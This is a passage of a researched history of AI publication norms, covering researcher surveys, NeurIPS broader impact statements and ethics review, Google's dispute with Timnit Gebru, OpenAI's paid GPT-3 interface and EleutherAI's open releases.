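Many of the people who made fun of OpenAI in February 2019 were famous, but nobody knew how many others agreed with them. Looking back at 2019, CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, recalled that many machine learning researchers had criticised OpenAI's decision, while people who worked on AI policy had mostly welcomed it. A survey in the autumn of 2019, when OpenAI was still withholding the largest GPT-2 model, provides better evidence.

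### What ordinary researchers thought

*Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues, 2021) reported the results of a survey emailed to 3,030 people who had published at the NeurIPS or ICML conference. Between 16 September and 13 October, 524 of them (17%) answered at least some of the questions.

Zhang and colleagues asked whether institutions that do machine learning research should practise pre-publication review. Under their definition, when a piece of work had some chance of doing harm, its lead and senior authors would spend at least an hour discussing the ethics of publishing it, and could decide to withhold part of it. Taking into account the time this would take researchers, 59% of respondents agreed, though only 20% strongly, and 33% disagreed.

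More researchers therefore sympathized with OpenAI's general argument than the reaction on Twitter suggested. But the question did not mention GPT-2, and a researcher could want some discussion before publication and still think OpenAI had reached the wrong conclusion.

The survey also measured support for the open-publication norm. Each respondent saw three of seven things that researchers might share and scored each one from 0 to 5. A score of 3 meant that the field should encourage researchers to share it, 4 that researchers needed a very strong reason not to share it, and 5 that they must share it every time.

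| Part of the research | Average score |
|---|---|
| High-level description of methods | 4.81 |
| Results | 4.63 |
| Detailed description of methods | 4.52 |
| Algorithms | 4.30 |
| Code | 3.74 |
| Training data | 3.54 |
| Trained model | 3.46 |

The high-level description got the top score from 84% of respondents, but the trained model got it from only 22%. OpenAI had shared the parts of GPT-2 that scored highest and withheld most of what scored lowest. By these researchers' standards, OpenAI could withhold those parts if it had a good reason, and its critics said it didn't have one.

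Zhang and colleagues found no significant difference between academia and industry in views on sharing. Industry researchers gave sharing trained models a lower average score than academics did, 3.05 against 3.54, but only 42 of them answered that question. The argument over GPT-2 was probably not simply between universities and companies.

Respondents also rated how far they would trust various organisations to shape advanced AI in the public interest, from 0 (no trust at all) to 3 (a great deal). OpenAI had the highest average of the ten companies on the list, at 1.50, just ahead of Microsoft at 1.43 and DeepMind at 1.37. Facebook scored 0.58. OpenAI's score was still only halfway between "not too much trust" and "a fair amount", and below the 2.12 for scientific associations. There is no figure from before February, so the survey cannot show whether the GPT-2 affair had raised or lowered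 trust in OpenAI.

Zhang and colleagues compared the respondents with a sample of people who had not answered. Respondents had fewer citations and were more likely to be doctoral students or to work at a university. The survey was therefore more likely to miss senior people in company labs, who included some of OpenAI's best-known critics.

### Where the conference rules came from

GPT-2 prompted much discussion about publishing, and in March 2019 the Partnership on AI held a dinner on the subject. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-2 as the main example when introducing their own questions about publishing. CSET credited OpenAI with having "kickstarted" the discussion, though it noted that the field had agreed on no firm norms that year. Several conferences already had rules by the time the Partnership on AI published its six recommendations in May 2021, in the white paper *Managing the Risks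 of AI Research*.

Those rules come from a proposal made in 2018, the year before GPT-2. The computer scientist Brent Hecht and colleagues in the Future of Computing Academy, a group within the main professional body for computing, argued that papers in their field habitually described the benefits of the work and left out the harm. They were worried about privacy, democracy and jobs. As Shevlane recounts in his third chapter, they chose peer review because it already stood between researchers and publication, and they could "leverage the gatekeeping functionality". They wanted authors to discuss the harms of their work as well as the benefits, and reviewers to check that they had.

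The more immediate cause was trouble at NeurIPS itself. An organiser of the 2020 conference, whom Shevlane calls Taylor, told him that the previous year's committee had passed on the problem of papers that people condemned as unethical after the conference had accepted them. Taylor named one whose program drew a person's face from a recording of their voice, which a well-known AI ethics researcher had called transphobic. Critics also attacked a paper on guessing whether a news photograph came from a left-leaning or right-leaning publication, which included a method for making politicians' faces look more left-wing or right-wing. In Shevlane's reading, people objected to both papers because of the questionable assumptions behind them, and not mainly because criminals might download the programs.

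A colleague showed Hecht's proposal to the organisers, and Taylor said that it made a lot of sense to them. This account does not mention GPT-2. GPT-2 certainly made misuse a familiar topic and may have made researchers more willing to accept a rule, but NeurIPS would probably have introduced some kind of ethics review without it.

### The NeurIPS rule of 2020

For the 2020 conference, the organisers required every paper to include a broader impact statement, which covered the work's ethical aspects and its possible good and bad consequences for society. The statement came after the main text and did not count towards the eight-page limit. If the work was very theoretical or general, authors could write that the statement was not applicable.

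Reviewers checked whether authors had addressed the subject adequately. They or the senior person overseeing the reviews could also flag a paper as ethically worrying. If a flagged paper was otherwise likely to be accepted, the organisers sent it to ethics reviewers. The organisers had recruited the ethics reviewers on the recommendation of senior people at a conference on fairness in computing and ethics teams in company labs.

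Prunkl and colleagues (2021) report in *Institutionalising Ethics in AI through Broader Impact Requirements* that thirteen papers went to the ethics reviewers. The conference rejected four of them and accepted seven on condition that the authors revise the impact section or remove a problematic dataset. It accepted about 1,900 papers in all.

The official instructions were short and somewhat contradictory. Nanayakkara, Hullman and Diakopoulos (2021), in *Unpacking the Expressed Consequences of AI Research in Broader Impact Statements*, note that the organisers told authors on one page that they would not reject a paper solely because of its statement, and on another that they might reject one on ethical grounds. The two rules are compatible, since a paper with a dull statement can still be harmless, but an anxious author could easily have confused them. Taylor said the vagueness was deliberate.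 The organisers expected a range of answers in the first year, which later authors could use as precedents.

To fill the gap, seven researchers, including Carolyn Ashurst, Carina Prunkl, Allan Dafoe and Shevlane, published an unofficial guide to writing the statements. Several of them later studied the rule, and their criticisms are more convincing because they had tried to make it work.

### What authors wrote

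For *AI Ethics Statements* (2021), Ashurst, Hine and colleagues collected the statements from all 1,898 papers. They sorted the short ones by hand and concluded that in 185 papers, about 10%, the researchers had in effect declined to write one. The share was 25% for theory papers and 2% for application papers. The average statement was 169 words long, or about seven sentences, and the shortest was the two words "Not applicable".

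Nanayakkara and colleagues also counted words, and found that synonyms for "positive" appeared 4.6 times in the average statement and synonyms for "negative" 3.6 times. They call this a crude measure, because an author can promise better medical care without using any of the words on the list. But they found the same tendency when they read the statements. Some authors named no bad consequences, and others wrote a paragraph of benefits followed by a short caveat, such as a sentence admitting that armies might use the method.

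Nanayakkara and colleagues sorted a random sample of 300 statements by theme. Efficiency came up in 30%, bias in 24%, robustness and reliability in 21% and privacy in 19%. Only 18 statements, or 6%, discussed effects on the media, such as false news and fake images, which had been OpenAI's main worry about GPT-2. Most papers at the conference had nothing to do with generating text or pictures, so the low figure doesn't mean that researchers had forgotten this worry. One team argued that its method only improved on what anyone could already do, and so was unlikely to help anybody misuse the technology. Critics had made much the same point about GPT-2, and it would apply to most papers.

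*Like a Researcher Stating Broader Impact For the Very First Time* (Abuhamad and Rheault, 2020) reports an online survey run from Element AI, a company in Montreal. Most of the 50 respondents had submitted a paper to the conference. The vast majority had spent less than two hours on their broader impact statement, and just under half had spent less than one. Some resented the extra work or felt unqualified to do it, and one wrote, "If I liked writing fiction I would be writing novels." Others said that having to think about broader impact was the most valuable part, and 16% had asked someone else for help. These percentages are only a rough guide because the respondents were few and chose whether to take part, though Shevlane heard the same complaints in his interviews.

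OpenAI wrote the longest statement, with 4,337 words on misuse, unfairness and energy use in its GPT-3 paper. Some of the paper's authors had worked mainly on that analysis. Ashurst and colleagues count the statement as evidence that the rule could encourage serious thought. But the rule probably did not cause this work, because OpenAI already employed policy staff and had been writing about the misuse of its models for more than a year.

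### Why peer review fits the task badly

Shevlane argues that the rule was weak because it relied on a system that judges one paper at a time, while AI rarely changes society through a single paper. He gives the example of backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight in a neural network during training. A famous paper introduced it in 1986, but it became important only when researchers combined it with other techniques and much more computing power. Reviewers in 1986 could not have foreseen uses such as deepfakes.

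Taylor gave a similar reason for excusing theoretical work, where "the string of causation is so distant" that speculating about it would not lead to any action. Shevlane replies that this excuse would cover much of NeurIPS. Fewer than 20% of the 2019 papers were classed as applications, and most of the others offered general methods. A defender of the rule on Twitter conceded that a single paper might be the wrong scale, but feared that researchers would not think about consequences unless some step in their work required it. This is a fair reason to make the statements a habit, but it does not show that they prevent harm.

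Authors also had good reasons to write nothing interesting. They wanted reviewers to accept their papers, so they kept to safe subjects such as climate change and unemployment. An academic whom Shevlane calls Khal said that arguing with a reviewer about a step in a proof was hard enough without risking a paper over a disagreement on ethics. Several interviewees thought that lawyers and press officers would check what company researchers wrote, because a journalist could easily turn an honest paragraph into an embarrassing headline.

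Shevlane found a case of this caution at the 2022 ICLR conference. A paper on training software agents had described its problem as relevant to artificial general intelligence, which might one day escape human control. A reviewer complained that this lacked nuance and asked for the implications of the paper itself. The researchers deleted the passage and wrote that they could foresee no negative social impact. The request was reasonable under the rules, but it led to a less candid statement about a risk that some AI researchers take very seriously.

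The conference's only real power was to reject papers, and the organisers could hardly ever use it. GPT-3 is the clearest example. The Partnership on AI later listed research that shifts the field's whole approach among the kinds that may carry higher risk, and many people thought GPT-3 was the biggest advance in years. OpenAI was worried about misuse and bias. NeurIPS accepted the paper and gave it a Best Paper award. This was quite reasonable on scientific grounds, but it means that a strict rule about dangerous capabilities would have first affected the papers the field most admires, and authors would not have tolerated that for long.

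After publishing a paper, a conference also can't see how it is used. Authors don't know who is using their method and have no right to stop them. They can put a warning in the text, though readers are free to ignore it, and ethics reviewers sometimes asked for one. Reviewers of a paper on speeding up medical scans, for example, wanted it to include a warning that doctors should not use the technique without further study.

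Shevlane contrasts this with an episode in physics. In 1939 Leo Szilard, who feared that Nazi Germany would build a nuclear weapon, persuaded colleagues to send papers on nuclear fission to the journal *Physical Review*, which would record the date and delay printing them. The physicists could then keep the credit for their discoveries without making them public. The scheme collapsed when a French team published the key result in *Nature*. An AI conference could in principle try something similar, but it would also face the problem of others publishing first. NeurIPS did not try this. Its reviewers mostly examined how authors had treated people, animals and data during the research, and how they wrote about its consequences.

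### From statement to checklist

The organisers of the 2021 conference dropped the separate statement. According to Ashurst and colleagues, they had surveyed authors and consulted widely, and concluded that authors wanted both more guidance and more flexibility. Authors instead filled in a checklist about good research practice, and one question was whether they had discussed any potential negative effects on society. The organisers still expected this discussion, but authors could put it wherever they liked. The organisers' examples of harm included disinformation, fake profiles and surveillance.

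In 2020 authors could write impact statements of any length after the main text. In 2021 discussion of harm counted toward the page limit, and authors could use the one extra page they were given for another experiment instead. Ashurst and colleagues noted that this gave authors a reason to write less about harm. They also thought that one year, with little guidance, had been too short a trial to show what the statements could achieve.

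Ethics review grew. NeurIPS recruited 105 ethics reviewers, who looked at every flagged paper, whether or not it was likely to be accepted. The organisers said the purpose was to educate authors, not police them. The conference accepted eight papers on condition that the authors made changes. It rejected one paper on ethical grounds and nearly 7,000 for scientific reasons.

Shevlane read the reviews of 14 papers. In two cases, the review changed the paper's discussion but not what a reader could do with its method. One paper proposed a way to identify people by their style of playing chess, and implied that the same method might work on their writing. The conference asked for a fuller discussion of the risk to privacy. The revised paper argued in a new section that it was better to study such methods first in a harmless setting like chess, and the conference accepted it. Shevlane calls this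 argument a justification invented afterwards. The other paper described a way to steer the output of language models such as GPT-2. The ethics reviewers objected to its breezy optimism, and the revised paper borrowed a phrase from one of the reviews about how complex the problem was.

Shevlane is right that this does nothing to slow the spread of a dangerous technology, but the 2021 organisers had not promised that it would. They hoped that researchers who had to think about consequences would choose their later projects differently. Shevlane did not try to measure whether they did, and the word counts and surveys from 2020 can't show it either.

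Other conferences adopted versions of the scheme. The main language processing conferences asked for some form of impact statement and ran their own ethics reviews. ICLR, ICML and CVPR, the largest computer vision conference, encouraged or expected authors to discuss ethical issues. NeurIPS extended its checklist, and by 2024 it also asked authors whether they had described safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. Its first example was pretrained language models. Authors could answer no if they explained why. This question is closer to the one OpenAI raised with GPT-2, but it applies only to people who submit a paper.

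### Review inside a company: Google and Timnit Gebru

Companies can stop a paper before it reaches a conference, and they may have an interest in its conclusions. In late 2020 Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team, was working on a paper with the linguist Emily Bender of the University of Washington and others. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* criticised the rush to build ever larger language models, a technology Google was already using in its search engine. It discussed the energy the models consume, the prejudices in collections of text too big for anyone to check, and people's readiness to find meaning in fluent text that has no understanding behind it.

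Google's managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the names of Google employees. She asked who had reviewed it and exactly what they had said, and wrote that she would arrange to leave if the company did not meet her conditions. In early December Google announced that it had accepted her resignation, but Gebru said it had fired her. Jeff Dean, the head of AI research at Google, said that internal reviewers had received the paper a day before the deadline instead of the required two weeks, and that it ignored relevant work, including research on making models more efficient. More than a thousand Google employees signed a letter of protest. The paper came out at an academic conference the following March.

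Reviewers commonly object that a paper leaves out relevant research, but they normally ask the authors to add it. Pre-publication review must be able to stop publication if it is to matter, and Google's could, but it left out the open discussion with the authors that Zhang and colleagues had included in their definition. The Electronic Frontier Foundation had warned in 2019 that companies might use the language of responsibility to justify secrecy. In this case, Google used its review process against researchers who were warning about the risks of language models. The 59% of researchers who had endorsed pre-publication review a year earlier had not had to consider what should happen when the harm is to the employer.

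## GPT-3 is offered only through a paid interface, 2020

By the time OpenAI had a stronger model than GPT-2, it also had investors who expected a return. On 11 March 2019, less than four weeks after announcing GPT-2, it moved most of its staff from the non-profit into a new "capped-profit" company (OpenAI, 2019). First-round investors could earn at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that would go to the non-profit. The non-profit's board kept control of the company. Only a minority of board members could hold a stake, and only members without one could vote when the investors' interests might conflict with OpenAI's mission.

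OpenAI said it needed billions of dollars, largely for computing. Its main competitors belonged to companies with huge cloud businesses and did not pay market rates for computers, Fortune (2019) reported, and Elon Musk, the biggest initial donor, had reduced his commitment in early 2018. OpenAI promised that its daily work would not change and that for now it would develop new technologies, "not commercial products".

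The change started another argument. Irpan (2020), in *So Hey, That Open AI LP Thing*, recalled writing about it the next day but not sharing the post widely because "lots of people were yelling". TechCrunch wrote that readers would now be much more justified in attributing a profit motive to OpenAI's work, and quoted Clark as saying that the lab had been discussing the plan with everyone involved for more than a year. OpenAI was therefore already planning to take investors' money when it withheld GPT-2. That gave suspicious researchers a stronger case, but OpenAI had no product based on GPT-2 to protect, and it published the whole model that November.

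Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019 and became its exclusive cloud provider. In its announcement, OpenAI (2019) wrote that the most obvious way to cover its costs was to build a product, "but that would mean changing our focus". It intended to license some of its technology instead, with Microsoft as its preferred partner. OpenAI launched a product less than eleven months later.

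### A long, dull paper

In May 2020 OpenAI researchers posted a paper on GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). GPT-3 was mostly a much larger GPT-2. Its biggest version had 175 billion weights, more than 100 times as many as the biggest GPT-2. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 570 gigabytes of text, compared with 40 for GPT-2, according to the workshop report *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021).

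The added size let GPT-3 pick up a task from instructions and examples in the prompt, without retraining, an ability GPT-2 had shown only faintly. A user could write "Translate English to French", give "sea otter" and its French equivalent as an example, and then write "cheese", and GPT-3 could often reply "fromage". It correctly answered 83% of a set of common-sense questions about the physical world, more than any earlier model, though it generally did worse at reading comprehension than models fine-tuned for that task. It also wrote news articles that readers generally could not tell from real ones. OpenAI therefore had better grounds for worrying about misuse than in 2019.

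The paper gave the number of layers, the network dimensions and the main training settings for eight sizes of the model. According to the paper, OpenAI trained each on 300 billion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI did not release the weights or the training text.

OpenAI had announced GPT-2 with a blog post and demonstrations for journalists. It published no blog post about the GPT-3 paper, and the researchers announced it on Twitter. Cameron, the senior member of staff Shevlane interviewed, said that OpenAI had delayed the paper by months and then released "just a really big, dull paper", full of graphs and analysis. The staff did not want to speed up a race towards artificial general intelligence, but they also worried that another lab might publish first if they delayed.

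Connor Leahy, who had withheld his own copy of GPT-2, thought the GPT-3 paper did great harm even though OpenAI withheld the model. He told Shevlane that serious researchers had considered it silly just to make models bigger, which had usefully slowed the field, until OpenAI showed them that it worked.

### Access without the weights

On 11 June 2020 OpenAI launched its first commercial product, an application programming interface (API), which is a fixed way for one program to send requests to another. Customers sent text over the internet, and GPT-3, running on OpenAI's computers, sent back a continuation. OpenAI kept the weights. The service began as a private trial with a waiting list, and OpenAI later charged by the amount of text.

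Cameron said the API began around January 2020 as a tool for OpenAI's own researchers, who discovered more about a model when more colleagues could try it. Then people realised the API might be good enough to sell. Cameron said OpenAI had "a slight incentive to try and make some money", and that doing so would help its relationship with Microsoft.

OpenAI (2020) gave three reasons for selling access instead of publishing the models. The first was that sales would pay for its research, safety and policy work. The second was that few organisations other than big companies could run such large models, so an API would make them available to smaller ones. The third was that OpenAI could respond to misuse more easily, since it could change or withdraw access but could not recall a published model. The current version of this explanation dates from September 2020, but VentureBeat's *OpenAI launches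 an API to commercialize its research* had already quoted the argument about misuse at the launch.

The API gave OpenAI three kinds of control. Developers needed its approval before launching an application, and its staff asked who would use the application, how it might go wrong and how freely people could generate text with it. OpenAI could also monitor inputs and outputs. By March 2021 GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day, far too many for people to read, so OpenAI built programs to look for particular problems, such as political text. It could also cut off customers. Its rules came to cover uses that had hardly featured in the argument over GPT-2, including sorting people by race or religion, medical diagnosis and writing articles to rank highly in search results.

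These controls worked unevenly. In April 2021 OpenAI's monitoring found that some players of AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that used GPT-3, were generating sexual stories about children. OpenAI told the game's makers to add a filter, and players complained that it blocked innocent phrases such as "8-year-old laptop". But in the summer of 2020 Liam Porr, a student at Berkeley, had used a doctoral student's access to generate self-help articles and spent two weeks posting them online as if a person had written them. One reached the top of Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers. Porr stopped by choice, not because OpenAI had noticed. He pointed out that the text of a blog post doesn't show whether its publisher will disclose that a machine wrote it.

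### The case for structured access

Shevlane calls this approach structured access, in which a lab gives people controlled use of a model through an interface instead of handing over the model itself. He argues that this prevents misuse better than either publishing a model or withholding it.

When OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages, it could choose only which size to publish and when. A smaller model is worse at nearly everything, so withholding the larger one hindered novelists as much as spammers. With an API, OpenAI could allow some uses of GPT-3 and forbid others. It could not take back a GPT-2 model after publishing it, but it could let people use the largest GPT-3 from the start and tighten the rules when something went wrong.

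OpenAI (2024) later said in a submission to the US government that it had worked with Microsoft to find state-backed hackers using GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and disrupt their operations. It argued that it could not have done so if the hackers had been running the models on their own computers. Being able to do this is an advantage over publishing the weights, though the example comes from a company defending its own policy, and the hackers could still have turned to another model.

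Shevlane accepts the familiar objection that an API concentrates power in its owner, but thinks it also makes regulation easier. A government can order one company to block a harmful use, but would struggle to find everyone who had downloaded a model. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, gives more weight to the concentration of power. She had led OpenAI's report on GPT-2 and by then worked at Hugging Face, which distributes open models. She describes a scale from fully closed to fully open, on which more openness makes outside research easier and control harder. At the closed end, a few rich companies decide what counts as harm and gain influence over the whole field.

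Shevlane's argument is convincing as a comparison of tools, but a tool for control helps the public only if its owner uses it well. Outsiders had little means of checking whether OpenAI did. The company knew what its customers were building but, as Shevlane notes, had published no analysis of how people were using GPT-3.

### What researchers could and could not do

Academics did a lot of research through the API. They tested GPT-3 on school mathematics, measured how often it repeated common falsehoods and found that it associated Muslims with violence. Outside users also got it to write much better code than OpenAI's own staff had managed. Leahy, who wanted an open version, conceded that the API was in some ways more open than a download, because running a model as large as GPT-3 required equipment worth hundreds of thousands of dollars.

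Within a few months, OpenAI was giving free access to researchers at more than 15 universities, compared with four partner institutions for GPT-2. Contacts seem to have helped researchers get access. Shevlane got it after asking someone at OpenAI for an interview, and he saw a researcher complain on Twitter about being left out, then thank OpenAI's chief technology officer the next day. Quotas limited the size of experiments. One academic group used so much free computing that it briefly ranked as OpenAI's third-biggest customer, and OpenAI had to talk to the group about the cost.

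The more serious limits applied to everyone:

- Researchers could not see the weights, or how strongly each part of the network responded to a piece of text. Leahy thought that nearly everything interesting about GPT-3 happened there, before it produced an answer.
- They could not change the network freely. From December 2021 they could fine-tune GPT-3 on their own examples, but only on OpenAI's computers, and they could not alter a single connection to test what it did.
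- They could not search the training text, so when GPT-3 did something impressive they could not rule out that it had seen the answer.
- They could not compare versions from different stages of training to find out when an ability had appeared.
- They could not be sure of getting the same model next year. A member of the policy team told Shevlane that OpenAI could stay ahead of open competitors by updating its models and bringing out new versions. Anyone with downloaded weights can keep the old version, but an API customer depends on the owner to do so, which later caused trouble for published studies.

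Shevlane argues that most of these limits come from how OpenAI ran its API, and that a lab could offer more, for instance by letting researchers search the training text without downloading it. He says the quotas were meant partly to prevent large-scale misuse and partly to stop customers from copying GPT-3 by training another model on its answers. A company might hesitate to offer more access for the same reasons.

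### Why GPT-3 was harder to copy

Anyone unhappy with these terms could in principle build their own GPT-3. Li, in *OpenAI's GPT-3 Language Model*, estimated that this would take 355 years on a single graphics processor and cost $4.6 million at the lowest cloud price, about $1.50 an hour. With 1,000 processors, a team could finish in a little over four months. Li was writing for Lambda, which sells computing, but the figure is plausible because it is about 90 times the Brown students' estimate for one run of their GPT-2 copy, and GPT-3 took over 100 times as much computing. The figure assumes that training works the first time.

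Copying GPT-3 took engineering work and many machines as well as money. Leahy said that copying GPT-2 had been a matter of plugging the parts together, because the model fitted on one processor. Engineers had to split GPT-3 across many machines and keep them in step, which he could not have done alone. Google's free computing programme, which had supported several copies of GPT-2, could not spare enough machines for GPT-3.

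University researchers felt the difference most. An academic told Shevlane that companies had until recently built larger versions of the same systems as universities, but could now do kinds of research that universities could not. A university also had little reason to spend millions of dollars on one paper. When GPT-3 won its award at NeurIPS, a researcher complained on Twitter that no academic lab could have done the work that won it. Shevlane suggests that academics could concentrate on understanding large models while companies build them, but their research would then depend on what the companies let them see.

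The futility objection to withholding models was now much weaker. Copies of GPT-2 had appeared within months, but in February 2022, nearly two years after OpenAI trained GPT-3, nobody had published an open model of the same size, although volunteers were trying. Several companies, including DeepMind and Huawei, had built comparable models but kept them private. Cohere and AI21 sold access under rules much like OpenAI's. AI21's terms of use borrowed so closely from OpenAI's that AI21's own name sometimes linked to OpenAI's Charter. Withholding GPT-3 could still work as long as these companies didn't publish their models either.

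The objection still applied to the idea behind GPT-3. By publishing the paper, OpenAI had told every rich lab that a bigger model would be a much better one. Leahy thought that this did nearly all the damage, even though OpenAI kept the model itself private. That is a fair criticism from someone who fears a race to build more powerful AI. It matters less to someone worried about spam, because spammers need a working model, and building one from the paper would cost millions of dollars.

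### Microsoft's licence and the question of motive

On 22 September 2020 Microsoft (2020) announced that it had an exclusive licence to GPT-3, and said this would help it expand its cloud business "in a way that democratizes AI technology". OpenAI (2020) stressed that other customers could use the API as before. GeekWire explained that everyone else could send text to GPT-3, but only Microsoft would get the code and the advances behind it.

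Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI, told GeekWire that OpenAI should rename itself "ClosedAI" because it was in practice a for-profit company. Musk tweeted that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft" (Legal IT Insider, *Microsoft to accelerate AI solutions for customers after exclusively licensing OpenAI's GPT-3*). Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, disagreed. He thought OpenAI was still trying to benefit humanity and had to become more commercial to compete with company labs.

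In 2019 critics had mostly accused OpenAI of seeking attention. Now they were beginning to make the commercial-cover objection, the charge that a lab cites safety to justify secrecy whose real purpose is commercial. At the launch, The Next Web's *OpenAI to sell its headline-grabbing text generator as an API* (2020) had already contrasted OpenAI's earlier decision to withhold its text generator for fear of misuse with its new plan to sell it.

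OpenAI listed revenue as its first reason for offering GPT-3 through an API, so it was too strong to call safety a cover for commercial motives in 2020. A better objection is that safety and revenue were now reasons for the same policy. A lab worried about spam would keep the weights private, vet its customers and monitor their use, and so would a lab that wanted to charge for its model and stop rivals from copying it. Shevlane says he cannot tell how far OpenAI planned the API as a safety measure. It may have been mainly a business plan, with protection against misuse as a bonus, although he suspects that OpenAI would not have published GPT-3 even without a product to sell.

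The most useful evidence comes from cases in which OpenAI's caution went against its commercial interests. It refused some applications that people would have paid for, and it made AI Dungeon add a filter that annoyed players. These cases suggest that the safety rules were not just for show. But the sums were probably small, and a company selling a new product also has to protect its reputation. The licence is also inconclusive. Giving the code to one large, identifiable company is compatible with fear of misuse, but that fear does not explain why OpenAI chose its main investor.

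In late 2020 several safety researchers left OpenAI and founded Anthropic. Many onlookers inferred that they objected to its commercial direction, and cited the GPT-3 API as the obvious example. When Shevlane wrote in 2022, the departing researchers had not publicly criticised OpenAI.

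## EleutherAI and BigScience build open models, 2020 to 2022

Some researchers who disliked OpenAI's terms for GPT-3 decided to build their own models. EleutherAI, a group of volunteers on a chat server, tried first. BigScience followed, with more than a thousand registered participants and time on a French government supercomputer. Both groups planned to give their finished models away and thought that doing so was responsible.

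### A chat server and borrowed computers

Connor Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao founded EleutherAI on the chat service Discord in July 2020, two months after the GPT-3 paper. Leahy was the student who had built a poor copy of GPT-2 in 2019 and then decided not to release it. He still had free use of Google's chips from that project. In a retrospective on its first year, EleutherAI (2021) wrote that the founders "didn't actually expect to get very far", but it was the height of the pandemic and they had little else to do.

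OpenAI had not published GPT-3's training text, so the volunteers collected their own, called it the Pile, and published it at New Year 2021 for anyone to download and search. It contained more than 825 gigabytes of text from 22 sources. GPT-3 had learned from web pages, books and Wikipedia, and the Pile added medical papers, court opinions, patents, computer code, film subtitles and emails from the collapsed energy company Enron.

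A day later EleutherAI announced that CoreWeave, a company that rents out computers, would supply enough graphics processors to train a model the size of GPT-3. In return, the volunteers would thank CoreWeave publicly, publish the weights, and try to make a smaller version that was cheaper to run. Neither side paid the other. Stella Biderman, who helped lead the project, told members that CoreWeave was also excited about "breaking Microsoft's monopoly". Like Google, which had helped people copy GPT-2 in 2019, CoreWeave had a commercial reason to help, because people who run open models need to rent processors.

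EleutherAI's first models, called GPT-Neo, had 1.3 billion and 2.7 billion weights. The group thought of them as practice and left them on hard drives for months before releasing them on 21 March 2021. The group was surprised when people downloaded them more than 100,000 times. In June it released GPT-J, with 6 billion weights, which did about as well as the GPT-3 model closest to it in size.

A worldwide chip shortage delayed CoreWeave's processors, and EleutherAI never trained a model as large as GPT-3. It used 96 graphics processors to train GPT-NeoX-20B, which had 20 billion weights, about a ninth as many as GPT-3. The run crashed more than once because people forgot to clear a disk that was filling up with saved copies of the model. EleutherAI released the weights on 9 February 2022. Black, Biderman and colleagues (2022), in *GPT-NeoX-20B*, described it as the largest model of its type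 that anyone could download, as far as they knew.

EleutherAI was unusually open about how it made GPT-NeoX-20B. It listed every training setting and described a programming mistake that the team had noticed too late to restart the run. It also offered copies of the model saved every 1,000 steps during training, so that others could study when the model learned different things.

### The safety argument for release

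EleutherAI's *Why Release a Large Language Model*, published by July 2021, argued that releasing a model like GPT-3 would make AI safer. It said the first AI able to transform society might be a scaled-up version of current models, so researchers should study these models while they were still harmless. GPT-3 had been in use for some time without causing a catastrophe, so models of its size were evidently not "world-endingly dangerous". It added that researchers need a network's weights to work out what happens inside it, and that small models would not be enough because some abilities appear only in large ones.

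This is the strongest part of the argument, because outsiders could not do this kind of research through OpenAI's interface. But it concerns catastrophic AI, whereas OpenAI had withheld GPT-2 out of worry about spammers and propagandists. That GPT-3 had not taken over the world was not evidence of whether those people would use it effectively.

In response to concerns about misuse, EleutherAI argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 was done when OpenAI published the paper, which showed that building such a model was simple and mostly a matter of money. EleutherAI named six large models that companies and institutes had already announced. It also guessed that the most dangerous 1% of bad actors would cause more than 99% of the harm. It argued that these people could afford to build their own models, so withholding one would mainly hurt researchers.

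Neither percentage was measured, and the conclusion depends on the second. If much of the harm comes from people who can run a finished model but could never train one, publishing the weights matters a great deal. Shevlane and Dafoe had pointed to this group in 2020. EleutherAI also wrote that if random volunteers could build a model the size of GPT-3 in their free time, just about anyone could. But the volunteers never built one. After 19 months, with donated processors and some very capable programmers, they had a model a ninth of that size.

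EleutherAI's last argument was that language models were only the latest tool for misleading the public, since troll farms were already cheap and social media recommendation algorithms already spread falsehoods. EleutherAI compared language models to Photoshop, as Hugh Zhang had in 2019. It called the fear of them "security theatre", because a large company loses almost nothing by putting its model behind a commercial interface and then claiming to have contributed to safety. This is the plainest version of the commercial-cover objection, and it is right about the incentive. But "theatre" goes too far, because OpenAI did turn customers away and act on some of what it found.

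Black and colleagues also complained that people who opposed releasing language models were inconsistent, because they were not proposing to stop using the models themselves: "Rather, they are claiming that other people should not use them." They thought the companies and governments that could afford to train a model were far more likely than a random individual to do large-scale harm with it. They may be right about the harm, but the opponents' position is consistent, just as it is consistent for a hospital to use morphine and keep it locked away from the public.

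EleutherAI did not claim that releasing models was always right. Black and colleagues wrote that their case "hinges crucially on the particular circumstances of this release". They accepted that their release might slightly speed up work on more powerful AI, but expected the effect to be small because the leading labs already had better models and already knew that making them bigger worked. The earlier essay said that EleutherAI would not release a model with a quadrillion weights, about 5,700 times the size of GPT-3, because nobody could know what it might do. EleutherAI therefore agreed with OpenAI that a lab should sometimes withhold a model, but disagreed about when. It gave no test for models between the size of GPT-3 and a quadrillion weights.

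### How Leahy could hold both views

Leahy had kept his copy of GPT-2 private in 2019 after Buck Shlegeris warned him against setting a bad example. About a year and a half later, in VentureBeat's *Meet the people trying to replicate and open-source OpenAI's GPT-3*, he said that convincing fake content was getting cheaper to make, and that this trend would "not be meaningfully derailed whether we release a model or not". He thought the most his group could do was let academics study such models, "instead of having everything locked inside industry labs".

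In both years he was mostly afraid of a future AI far more powerful than GPT-2 or GPT-3, and he wanted people to have time to make it safe. He thought the GPT-3 paper had already used up some of that time, and EleutherAI could not undo that. The rich labs would learn nothing from EleutherAI's weights, but safety researchers who had no model of their own would find them useful. In 2019 OpenAI had asked for a pause, which it ended nine months later. With GPT-3 there was no pause to respect, because OpenAI was selling access and had given no sign that it would ever publish the weights.

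Shlegeris's argument still applies. A lab that one day wants time to make a dangerous system safe will remember that volunteers began trying to copy GPT-3 within two months of the paper. Leahy's two positions are consistent only if the people who copy harmless models can tell when they have reached a dangerous one and stop. EleutherAI's models stayed far behind the best ones, so it never had to find out whether it could do this.

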